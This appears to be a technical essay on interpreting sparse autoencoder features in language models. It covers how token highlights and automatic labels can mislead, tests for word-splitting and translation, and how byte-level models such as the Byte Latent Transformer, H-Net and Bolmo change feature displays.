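Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* (2025) shows how much a label can depend on which model writes it. This labelling method gives a language model 24 tokens around the peak, the strongest token, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. For one feature at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, illustrated by the phrase "non-consecutively included", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The first is more plausible, since features at layer 0 mostly respond to particular tokens. Another feature, at layer 20, is labelled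 "letter u" beside an excerpt containing the software name "libuv". The tokenizer probably made the "u" a separate token, but the excerpt alone doesn't show whether the feature responds to the letter, the software or something else.

Other failures are plausible, though none of these studies measures how often they occur:

- **Delimiters inside words.** The labelling model has its own tokenizer, and `Libert<<arian>>` prevents it from reading "Libertarian" in the usual way. It has to reassemble the word around the marks.
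- **Fragments without their word.** In Paulo and colleagues' excerpts, the active token can be anywhere. If its position is random, about one excerpt in 32 begins with it, and when that token is the last piece of a word, the rest of the word is missing.
- **Unreadable bytes.** In the dashboard mentioned earlier, the apostrophe in "Israel’s" becomes two � symbols. A labelling model might reasonably answer "encoding errors".
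- **Instructions that favour marked tokens.** The prompt describes the marked text as "special words", even when it consists of fragments. In fuzzing, the scoring model has to reject an excerpt unless every marked token fits the label, so it might reject a correct mark on `arian` because that piece alone doesn't mean "libertarian".

### What good scores can hide

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates four ways a label can fail. Clarity measures whether text written from the label activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural text that fits the label activates it more strongly than other text. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on text that fits. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model write more about the labelled subject.

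They calculate clarity from pairs of texts, one written to fit the label and one drawn at random:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\,P(a_{\text{fit}} > a_{\text{random}}) - 1\,\big|$$

Here $a$ is a text's activation. Clarity is 0 if the fitting text has the higher activation in half of the pairs, and 0.9 if it does in 95% of them.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongest natural examples all contain "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts rarely uses that expression. The error resembles labelling a feature for "Libertarian" from `arian` alone.

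Highlighted examples also omit every text on which the feature should have fired but didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such omissions without using labels. They gave a language model 15 examples on which a feature fired, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They tested 2,061 features from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that has about a million. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

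Poor quality in the generated texts doesn't explain the failures. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were generated, rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples. Splitting the same word into different tokens could explain some of the failures, as could absorption by a more specific feature. The rate across the whole dictionary may differ, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened, which together made up nearly four fifths of their original sample of 10,000.

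Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature, because many features can fit the same description, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, at different layers, have the same label, "references to coffee", but fire on different words. One of the three is the "coff" feature. Token highlights can distinguish such features, provided the display shows the same text for each.

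High scores do not show that the model has learned anything complex either, because labels for randomized models can score about as well as those for trained ones. The randomized copies of the smallest models did score noticeably lower than the trained originals. A further control by Heap and colleagues supports the explanation that consistent token vectors are enough to produce high scores. When they replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so that "Paris" had a different vector each time, the scores fell to about chance.

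A feature that responds to a word fragment may also disappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares training runs with different random starting values. The features that failed to reappear were concentrated among those responding to punctuation and pieces of words, while the stable ones more often represented words and concepts. A claim based on one fragment feature is therefore better supported if the feature also appears in a second run.

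### Tests a reader can run

Testing a highlight requires a way to run the model and autoencoder on new text, which some feature websites offer in the browser. Printing every token beside its word and its activation, including zeros, shows whether the highlight covers a whole word, a fragment, part of a character or a space. If it covers a fragment, the next test is to try other words that contain the same token. For example, a feature that fires on "coff" in "coffin" does not represent coffee alone.

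The remaining tests change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the highlight remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Split the word differently | The feature probably follows the word | It follows one piece, or the model failed to rebuild the word |
| Add or remove the leading space | It doesn't depend on that space | It follows one token, or a setting such as code where words often lack the space |
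| Change to capitals | It doesn't need the exact token | It depends on the spelling, or capitals change the context |
| Translate into another script | It probably follows the meaning | It follows the English word, or another feature covers the other language |
| Use another aggregation rule | The conclusion doesn't depend on the rule | The rule produced the conclusion, so the figure should show token values |
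| Replace the suspected cause | Something else is sufficient | The replaced text contributed |

Each change needs testing in several sentences, because a single sentence may contain something else that activates the feature. It is best to write down the expected result beforehand, because almost any outcome can seem to fit a label afterwards.

Translation is an especially informative test because "coffee" and its Japanese equivalent share no letters. Ronge and colleagues found a feature at layer 18 that fires on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, so it can't simply be responding to the token "coff".

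Changing the leading space often also changes the number of tokens, as with "Harvard", so the comparison should cover the whole word instead of the first token in each version.

A researcher should replace a suspected cause with a word of the same type and, if possible, the same number of tokens. Deleting the original word would shift everything after it. After the replacement, the researcher must rerun the model on the entire text.

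The opposite test inserts the cause into unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies it to features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. The researchers found the tokens on which each feature was strongest, put a few of them into text without any reasoning, and measured the effect:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

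The numerator is the change in average activation, and $s$ is the typical spread of activations within the two groups. If the average rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the spread is 2, then $d = 1$. The researchers counted a $d$ of 0.8 or more as a large effect. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features.

For the rest, they had a language model write two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate it. No feature passed every test. The standard is strict, but the method works just as well for a label such as "coffee". A tester can insert "coff" where it has nothing to do with coffee, then describe coffee without using that token.

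### When an unusual split disturbs the model

A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way. To test another split, a researcher has to give the model a list of token numbers directly. Such a list rarely if ever appears in the training data, so the highlight may vanish because the model failed to recognise the word, as with "show + n" earlier.

The risk depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues tested three chat-style models on random splits of English text. The best still performed well, but OLMo-2-7B kept only 73% of its usual performance. Finer splits reduced performance more. Models without chat training treated unusual splits as spelling mistakes and continued in misspelled nonsense, although they sometimes still understood the question. Much interpretability research uses models without chat training, and in these a feature for typing errors might fire on a resplit word that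 contains none.

The problem is worse outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that, across 27 languages, random splits caused average losses of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces, so the test is least reliable in those languages.

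A measure from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) can help to identify failed trials. It compares the state $h$ at the last piece of an unusual split with the state $h^c$ at the end of the normal one, after scaling both to length 1:

$$d = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{h^c}{\lVert h^c \rVert} \right\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(h, h^c)}$$

The distance is 0 when the states point the same way and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular. If it is large, a missing highlight is weak evidence about the feature. If it is small and the highlight still disappears, the feature probably depends on the pieces themselves. The study used 50 splits for each of 1,000 common words, but a dozen moderate splits will often be enough to test one highlight. If ordinary text already contains the word in two forms, such as "Harvard" with and without a leading space, comparing those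 forms should come first.

### An invented feature, tested

The following feature and its numbers are invented. Its automatic label is "canoes", and its strongest excerpts contain `vol<<canoes>>`. The tokenizer splits "volcanoes" into `␣vol` and `canoes`, on which the feature's activations are 0 and 8.0. Activations below 0.8 count as inactive.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "(canoes for hire)" | 0.2 on `canoes` | The label is wrong, and the token alone isn't enough |
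| Split as `␣volc` + `anoes` | 7.2 on `anoes`, distance 0.3 | The feature follows the word |
| Split as `␣v` + `ol` + `can` + `oes` | 0.5 on `oes`, distance 1.2 | The model probably failed to rebuild the word, so this result doesn't count |
| "(volcanoes)", without a leading space | 7.7 on `canoes` | The space doesn't matter |
| "VOLCANOES" | 6.1 on the last piece | The exact token doesn't matter |
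| 火山, Japanese for "volcano" | 5.6 | The feature probably follows the meaning |

But the highlight depends on the aggregation rule. With a threshold of 5, using the maximum or the last piece colours "volcanoes", while using the mean gives 4.0 and leaves it white. Someone who used the mean might conclude that the feature responds to mentions of volcanoes in Japanese but not in English.

The feature also has an activation of 3.0 on "slopes" in "The volcanoes are quiet, but people avoid the slopes." When a researcher replaces "volcanoes" with "mountains", the activation falls to 0.1. The earlier word therefore contributed to the colour on "slopes", and the feature doesn't respond to slopes in general.

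"Volcanoes, including later references to them" is a better label, but the researcher should still test it on new sentences, including some that describe eruptions without using the word "volcano". The original label's scores might also have raised suspicion, because it would probably have done well on fuzzing, where the marked letters spell "canoes", and badly on detection, where the excerpts have nothing to do with boats.

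### What a published figure should disclose

A reader can't repeat or question a highlight without knowing how the author made it. The figure, its caption or an appendix should give:

- the model, layer, autoencoder and feature number, and whether the text began with a start marker;
- the token boundaries, at least for every highlighted word;
- whether colour shows activation or an estimate of what caused it;
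- the threshold, the colour scale, and any rule that combines tokens into words or phrases;
- how the author treated spaces, special tokens and characters split between tokens;
- the source of the excerpts, how the author chose them, and how much earlier text the model had but the figure omits;
- who or what wrote the label, its scores, the kind of inactive excerpts used for scoring, and the score of a random baseline;
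- which tests the author ran, including those that failed or gave no clear answer.

For the invented feature, a short caption can cover most of this: "Colour shows token activation from 0 to 8.4, and thin lines separate tokens. Each word's value is the maximum over its tokens. We drew ten excerpts at random from each quarter of the activation range. The automatic label was 'canoes'. We replaced it after the feature did not fire on canoes but fired on 'volcanoes' in two scripts. One of two unusual splits gave no usable result."

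## Models that read bytes or characters

Some language models read text one character or byte at a time instead of using a subword tokenizer, so each activation corresponds to a specific character or byte. Researchers coloured text by these activations years before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Their displays show that much about the activations still has to be interpreted even when every colour is in the right place.

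### Character-by-character displays, 2015 to 2017

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text in order and carries a fixed-size set of numbers from each character to the next. The paper looks most closely at the LSTM, a type of recurrent network that stores these numbers in memory cells it can update, keep or reset at every step.

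To see what each cell did, they coloured each character by the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and others inside comments, while some grew stronger as indentation deepened. Another started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character until the next line break. A character-level network can track the number of characters in the line so far by changing a cell slightly at each step, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku needs several attention heads to compute it from token lengths.

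The colours were exact, but readers could learn very little about a letter from its colour, because each value depends on every character up to that point. The quotation cell could stay on for about 230 characters, so an "e" in the middle of a speech was blue because of a quotation mark several lines earlier.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracked something more abstract, whether a review was positive or negative. They had trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews. A cutoff on this unit's value at the end of a film review classified 92.3% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the model wrote produced reviews with the matching sentiment, although some of the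 negative ones still contained a positive sentence.

They coloured the text of six reviews by this unit's value. They describe the network's state at each byte as an "online summary of the sequence", so the colour shows a running estimate of sentiment. A neutral word that follows praise can therefore keep the colour of the praise. A display that scored each word separately would look much the same, but its colours would show the sentiment of individual words rather than of the text so far.

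Even with these models, the display has to use the string that the model read. Radford and colleagues put a line break and a space before each review to mark its start, so the review's first letter is at byte 2 instead of byte 0. A program that left out these two characters would place every colour two characters late.

### One activation per byte

The simplest current design applies an ordinary transformer to bytes. Such a model is called flat because every layer has one state per byte. Byte $t$ covers the interval $[t, t+1)$, so a display needs no token offsets, ## markers or stand-in alphabet. A leading space has its own position, so "Harvard" is the same seven bytes with or without a space before it. No single activation can cover a phrase such as "a lot of".

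The number of positions still differs from the number of visible characters:

| Text | Subword tokens in earlier examples | Positions in a character-level model | Positions in a byte-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣great | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Libertarian | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| ث | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 誕 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A byte-level model splits every Chinese character, including the frequent ones that subword tokenizers keep whole. The first byte of 誕 is E8, which begins 4,096 different code points. The second byte, AA, narrows these to 64, and the third identifies the character. A feature for births or birthdays is therefore unlikely to fire before the third byte, unless the context already makes the character predictable. The display still needs a rule for turning three activation values into one colour, but the split is regular because the first byte always shows how many bytes belong to the character.

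Reading code points instead of bytes avoids this, but covering all of Unicode requires a much larger vocabulary. Karpathy and colleagues needed only 87 characters for *War and Peace* and 101 for the Linux kernel. A code-point model would still have two values for an é stored as a letter plus a combining accent.

Some features that exist because of a tokenizer should disappear in a byte-level model. For example, the separate feature for digits in base64 depends on a tokenizer that merges adjacent digits. In a byte-level model, any digit can follow any other, so the reason for that feature is gone.

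Absorption probably remains, because the training penalty that causes it is the same whatever the model reads. Nobody seems to have measured either prediction.

The test of splitting a word into different tokens has no equivalent in a flat model, because a given string has only one sequence of bytes. This removes a useful check, but also the problem the check was designed to detect.

### How a flat byte model gathers a word

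The most detailed evidence on flat models comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues' *Byte Language Models* (October 2026). They trained byte-level and subword transformers with 200 million to 3 billion parameters on about the same amount of text. A subword token covered 4.56 bytes on average, so the byte models processed more than four times as many positions. In separate scaling tests, byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but subword models did better with the same amount of computation. On a test of spelling and rearranging letters and words, the one-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.6% and its subword counterpart scored 76.4%.

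The input to these byte models is richer than a single byte. The model adds vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes to the vector for the current one:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{5}\Big[E(x_i) + \sum_{n=5}^{8} E_n\big(\mathrm{Hash}(x_{i-n+1}, \dots, x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $E(x_i)$ is the vector for byte $i$, and $\mathrm{Hash}$ assigns each short string to one of 32,768 slots in a table of vectors. A first-layer feature that fires on the "n" of "Libertarian" could therefore be responding to "rtarian" instead of the "n". Different strings can also share a slot, so a feature might occasionally fire on an unrelated string, and a reader couldn't tell why from the text.

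Wang and colleagues then examined where the billion-parameter model stores information about a word. They gave it a prompt containing a phrase and its copy, and measured which letters of the original it attended to when predicting each letter of the copy. They used ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", so that the word boundaries lined up and they could average the results.

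In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and several consecutive letters of the copy attended to the same position. This happened even when the researchers removed the spaces, leaving 30 letters in a row, and also when they replaced the spaces with vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and".

The evidence from the attention maps is limited. Because every word has five letters, the maps don't show how attention would fall on words of mixed length. They also leave out three quarters of the model's layers, which use a different mechanism to combine information from earlier positions. Copying a word requires its spelling, so a position that is useful for copying may not be the one that holds the word's meaning.

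A second experiment tested whether later layers can work with groups of bytes. A smaller byte model read each prompt, and the researchers started a new span wherever this model found a byte hard to predict. They set the threshold to give about one span for every four bytes. For a chosen range of layers, they replaced the states within each span by their average, ran the layers on the shorter sequence, and added the resulting changes back to the original byte states:

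$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i \in P_j} h_i, \qquad\qquad \hat h_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

In these formulas, $h_i$ is the state at byte $i$, $P_j$ is the set of bytes in span $j$, and $\Delta_j$ is the change that the layers made to the average $z_j$. The index $j(i)$ is that of the most recent span that had ended by byte $i$. A byte in the middle of a span therefore receives the change computed for the span before it, which keeps later bytes from influencing earlier ones.

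With a quarter of the model's 28 layers (21 to 27) running this way, performance stayed close to normal across the tasks without any retraining. Results began to recover only when the range started at around layer 17, which fits the idea that earlier layers need the separate bytes to assemble words. The same treatment damaged the subword model almost wherever it was applied. Part of that difference may come from an uneven comparison, since a span of four subword tokens covers about 18 bytes and often several words.

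The experiment compresses only the prompt and keeps the original byte states alongside the averages. It shows that one update per span is enough for these layers. It does not show that averaging is the right way to combine a feature's activations, since averaging byte states before the encoder can give a different result from averaging activations after it.

The third result concerns how hard each byte is to predict. Loss measures this in bits per byte:

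$$x_i = \frac{-\log_2 p(T_i \mid T_{<i})}{m_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the next unit of text, a byte or a token, and $m_i$ is its length in bytes. For the two models with a billion parameters, the losses were spread very differently:

| Model | Bytes with a loss below 0.1 bits | Bytes with a loss above 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Subword | 16.3% | 2.4% |

The byte model predicts more than half of all bytes with almost no loss, but its loss on a few is very high. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses over the spans that a subword tokenizer would have produced, most of the difference from the subword model disappeared. For example, suppose the byte model's losses on the letters of a six-letter word are 6, 2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, a total of 8.4. A subword model that predicts the whole word with the same total loss averages 1.4 bits per byte.

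Averaging over uniform groups of four bytes reproduced the subword distribution less closely, so both the number and position of the boundaries matter. A subword tokenizer tends to put a hard-to-predict first letter in the same token as the easily predicted letters after it. These easy continuations also explain why a model with 200 million parameters picked the same next byte as the larger model 90.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% for subword tokens.

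### Why the colour may fall on one letter

These results suggest that a word's meaning in a byte-level model may again sit at one position. The final "n" of "Libertarian" is the first position with access to every letter, but the word could still continue as "Libertarians". Only the following space shows that it has ended. If later positions read the word's meaning from a position near its end, it would be useful for the model to assemble the meaning there. Yang and colleagues found that subword models do something similar when they receive single characters.

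A display of such a feature might darken only the last letter of an eleven-letter word, or only the space after it. That highlight would be smaller than the "arian" of a subword model, and readers could even more easily mistake it for a response to the letter. The last-piece rule becomes a last-byte rule, which misses the feature if it fires on the space. A value for the whole word should therefore cover the space as well as the letters, with a note in the caption.

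All of this is a prediction from attention patterns and pooled states. Testing it would require extracting a set of features from a flat model and counting how many peak at each position in the word.

### How the Byte Latent Transformer cuts text

Running a large transformer on every byte is expensive, so several designs group bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, developed at Meta, puts the cuts where the next byte is uncertain. Its groups are called patches. The process has six steps:

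1. A small byte-level model reads the text and gives a probability for each of the 256 possible next bytes.
2. The program computes the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how uncertain the small model is.
3. A new patch starts at every byte whose entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. A light encoder computes a state for each byte and combines the states in each patch into one vector.
5. A large transformer, which does most of the computation, processes one vector per patch.
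6. A light decoder uses the results to predict the bytes of the next patch.

*KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh with a related method, gives the entropy at byte $i$ as

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

If four bytes are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is 2 bits. If one byte has a probability of 0.99 and one other has the rest, it is about 0.08 bits. Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for starting a patch:

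$$H(x_i) > \theta_g \qquad\text{or}\qquad H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r$$

The first compares the entropy with a fixed threshold, and the second looks for a sudden rise.

The paper's example sentence ends "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." Many words could follow "by", so the entropy before "G" is high and a patch starts there. The entropy is still high after "G", so another patch starts at "e". After "Ge", the small model's predictions have low entropy through the end of the name, so no new patch starts. The name is therefore split into two patches, "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin".

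This division of the name doesn't follow linguistic boundaries, and it isn't fixed. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in repetitive text, such as multiple-choice questions, because repeated material is easy to predict. For their largest training run, they reduced this effect by using the second rule and clearing the small model's context at every line break. They also lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which improved the model's results on their tasks but required more steps. The same trained model can therefore divide the same sentence in different ways, so anyone publishing a highlight has to state the threshold as well as the model.

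This flexibility restores something like the splitting test. Testers can change the threshold so that the model divides the text differently, then check whether a feature still fires on the same name. The model's own rule produces each division, so the risk of an unnatural input is probably lower than with a forced subword split, although very different thresholds could still disturb the model.

In a subword model, a researcher can run every token in the vocabulary through the model to see whether a feature responds to only one. Patches have no fixed vocabulary, so they don't allow this check.

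### How H-Net learns its boundaries

The Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate model to decide where to cut. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced, learns its boundaries together with everything else. An encoder first computes a vector $\hat x_t$ for each byte. The model then compares each vector with the one before it:

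$$p_t = \frac{1 - \cos\big(W_q \hat x_t,\; W_k \hat x_{t-1}\big)}{2}$$

$W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors they produce. $p_t$ is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A chunk starts at the first byte and wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5.

H-Net keeps only the vectors at the boundary bytes and passes them to the main network. Afterwards it copies each result to all the bytes from that boundary up to the next one. Before copying, it blends each result with the one before:

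$$\bar z_j = P_j \hat z_j + (1 - P_j)\, \bar z_{j-1}$$

$\hat z_j$ is the main network's output for chunk $j$, and $P_j$ is the value of $p_t$ at the boundary where the chunk starts. With $P_j = 1$, the bytes receive only $\hat z_j$. With $P_j = 0.6$, they receive 60% of $\hat z_j$ and 40% of the earlier blend. The blending makes training possible because a boundary either exists or doesn't, so it can't be adjusted gradually, but a small change in $P_j$ slightly changes the blend and therefore the model's predictions.

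Left alone, the model might keep nearly every byte or almost none. An extra term in the training loss prevents this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

$F$ is the share of bytes that start a chunk, $G$ is the average of $p_t$, and $N$ is the target chunk length. For $N = 6$, the term equals 6 when every byte starts a chunk, 1.2 when none does, and 1 when both $F$ and $G$ are 1/6. The models that Hwang and colleagues trained with this target ended up with 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per chunk, close to the 4.6 bytes of an average GPT-2 token.

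On English text, the version with one level of chunks placed most of its boundaries at spaces, though the researchers gave it no labels for word boundaries. In the two-level version, the lower level also cut after the first few letters of many words, and the upper level grouped words into phrases like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed spaces from the text, the model often still cut between words.

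H-Net's chunks don't always follow word boundaries. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives an example in which a model with H-Net's usual chunking splits "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", puts "the" in the same chunk as "ecking", and cuts "model" into three. A modified training method kept "checking" and "model" whole. Neither H-Net's formula nor the entropy rule takes account of characters, so a boundary could also fall between the bytes of a character such as 誕.

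### From a chunk back to the text

A feature in the middle layers of these models has one activation per chunk, which a display has to convert to values for individual bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer's example sentence, 60 bytes come before the author's name. Suppose a feature for fantasy authors has an activation of 0 on the patch "G" and 9 on the patch "eorge R.R. Martin". The feature and its activations are invented, but the patches come from Pagnoni and colleagues.

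The program first needs the boundaries that the model used in this run. It can't recover them from the text alone, as it could with a fixed tokenizer. Adding up the patch lengths puts "G" at bytes [60, 61) and the second patch at [61, 78). All of these characters take one byte, so no further conversion is needed. Comparing the patches with the words then gives:

| Word | Bytes | Bytes in the active patch | Maximum | Character-weighted mean |
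|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | [60, 66) | 5 of 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| R.R. | [67, 71) | 4 of 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Martin | [72, 78) | 6 of 6 | 9 | 9 |

A tool that added up each word's maximum would report 27, although the model computed a single activation of 9. The accurate display is one block from "e" to "n", outlined to show that it has one value. "G" stays white, but the model still used it, because the second patch can draw on the earlier patch "G".

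If the same name appears again, even its "G" may be predictable to the small model. The whole name could then join the patch before it, and the highlight would also cover the "G" and perhaps the word "by". A reader comparing the two highlights might conclude that the feature had responded to more of the text the second time, even though only the patch boundaries had moved.

H-Net adds a further choice. In "new product!", suppose that chunks start at "n", at the space and at the exclamation mark. The vector that H-Net keeps for the second chunk comes from the space. The encoder reads from left to right, so this vector can summarise "new" and the space but has no access to "product". H-Net then copies the result forwards. Three different stretches of text have a claim to the colour:

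| What the colour would show | Stretch of text |
|---|---|
| The text that the vector can summarise | new␣ |
| The bytes that receive the result | ␣product |
| The bytes that the result helps to predict | product! |

The last two differ by one position because the state at each byte predicts the following byte. *SOMBRERO* (2026), which measures where such models put their boundaries, likewise warns readers of its illustrations that the model still predicts the first character of a chunk from the previous chunk. A feature for newness that fires on this vector would colour "product" if the display followed only the copying step. The first option is the closest to an ordinary token highlight, which marks text the model has already read. It is the better default, provided the caption names it.

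Comparing highlights between two models is harder still when their boundaries differ. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, a position paper from August 2026, proposes a way to measure the difference. It treats every byte as either a boundary or not and calculates

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - F_1 = 1 - \frac{2S}{A + B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of boundaries in the two models and $S$ is the number they share. If each model places 100 boundaries and 90 coincide, the divergence is 0.1. The measure would work equally well for one model at two thresholds. When it is low, a difference between two highlights probably comes from the features. When it is high, the researcher should convert both to bytes before comparing them, and expect some differences to come from the cuts.

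Haltiuk also suggests that a model's knowledge and its boundaries might be largely independent, so that either could change without the other. The two experiments that would test this hypothesis are planned but not yet done. Haltiuk expects the boundaries to be harder to change than the knowledge, because they determine what the large middle network receives. The main concern for feature research is that a model could keep its abilities after its boundaries changed, while each of its middle-layer features covered a different stretch of text.

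### Subword models converted to bytes

A model can produce byte-level predictions without having any byte-level activations. One type of conversion leaves a subword model unchanged and calculates byte probabilities from its token probabilities. For example, if the next token is `world` with probability 0.5, `wor` with 0.1, `there` with 0.3 and `t` with 0.1, then the next byte is "w" with probability 0.6 and "t" with probability 0.4. This calculation happens after the model has run, so the model still has one internal state per token, and displaying its features involves the same difficulties as for any other subword model.

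A deeper conversion replaces the model's input and output. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that all leading language models still used subword tokens, and that training byte-level models from scratch to keep pace with them would cost too much. They instead converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, with less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model reads and writes bytes but keeps the original transformer in the middle.

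The first stage of the conversion freezes that transformer and trains new parts around it. A boundary predictor learns to cut the text where the old tokenizer would have cut it, and it soon agrees with the tokenizer on more than 99% of bytes. An encoder learns to produce one vector per patch that has the same effect as the old token's vector. The training compares the states after the first four layers of the frozen transformer:

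$$\big\lVert\, M_{1:4}(\text{patch vectors}) - M_{1:4}(\text{token vectors}) \,\big\rVert$$

$M_{1:4}$ stands for those four layers. The closer this distance is to zero, the more closely the middle network behaves as it did before, with one position for each old token. This fits Haltiuk's early measurements, in which Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of the tokenizer it learned from. If "Libertarian" was two tokens in the original model, it is most likely two patches in the converted one, and a feature for libertarians should still activate on the second.

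Matching a tokenizer this closely requires looking ahead. A subword tokenizer may treat "Wor" as a token in "Hello Wor!" but use a single token for "World", so the decision after "r" depends on what follows. H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer can't look ahead, because they decide each boundary from the text so far. Minixhofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with "flowerbed". A model that can't see the next byte has to either cut after "flower" even in "flowers", or wait until the "b" and produce the odd patch "flowerb". Bolmo's predictor compares each byte with the next one, so it can cut after "flower" in "flowerbed" without also cutting there in "flowers". The end of a highlight in Bolmo can therefore depend on the letter after it.

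The old tokens also survive at the byte level. Bolmo adds to each byte's vector the original model's vector for the longest token that ends at that byte:

$$e_i = E_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + E_{\text{token}}(\text{longest token ending at } i)$$

The vector at the last letter of "coffin" could be the one for a token such as `fin` or for the whole word, depending on the vocabulary. A feature on that letter might respond to the token, as it would in a subword model, even though the model's input is a string of bytes.

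The second stage trains the whole model, including the middle. The positions stay close to the old tokens, but directions in the state may change meaning, so it makes sense to check how well an autoencoder from the original model reconstructs the new model's states before reusing it. Minixhofer and colleagues can also train the converted model to use longer patches, which makes it faster, but the patches then no longer closely match the old tokens.

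Researchers can look for features in more than one part of each of these models. A feature from Bolmo's encoder has a value for every byte, while one from its middle network has a value for every patch. If a figure is labelled only "byte-level model", readers cannot tell whether the colours show byte values or patch values.

### No feature dictionaries yet

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on a byte-level text model, whether flat or grouped. This finding applies only to text. DNA models also read single characters, and *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports that one of them, Evo 2, has one input position per nucleotide. Features in such a model would be easy to place on the sequence, but they could not show where in a written word its meaning is located.

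Training a dictionary on a flat text model would bring new difficulties. With the same number of training states as a subword dictionary, it would cover less than a quarter as much text. Neighbouring bytes within a word probably have similar states, which would make the sample less varied. And since more than half of all bytes are almost fully predictable, an autoencoder might use many features for common letter sequences, much as existing autoencoders memorise common tokens.

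Automatic labelling would need different evidence for byte-level models. Some labelling methods rely partly on the output tokens that a feature promotes. In a subword model, a feature on "libertarian" might promote "Party", which helps identify the feature. A byte-level model outputs one byte at a time, so the same feature could promote only a space, and then a "P" at the next position. Complete words that the model generates with the feature switched on would be more useful evidence.

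As a small first experiment, a researcher could train an autoencoder on a middle layer of a flat model, select features whose labels name a word or a concept, and record whether each one peaks on the first letter, in the middle, on the last letter or on the following space. Running the same sentences without spaces would separate features that depend on the space from those that track the word itself. Including words of different lengths would cover cases that the five-letter phrases did not.
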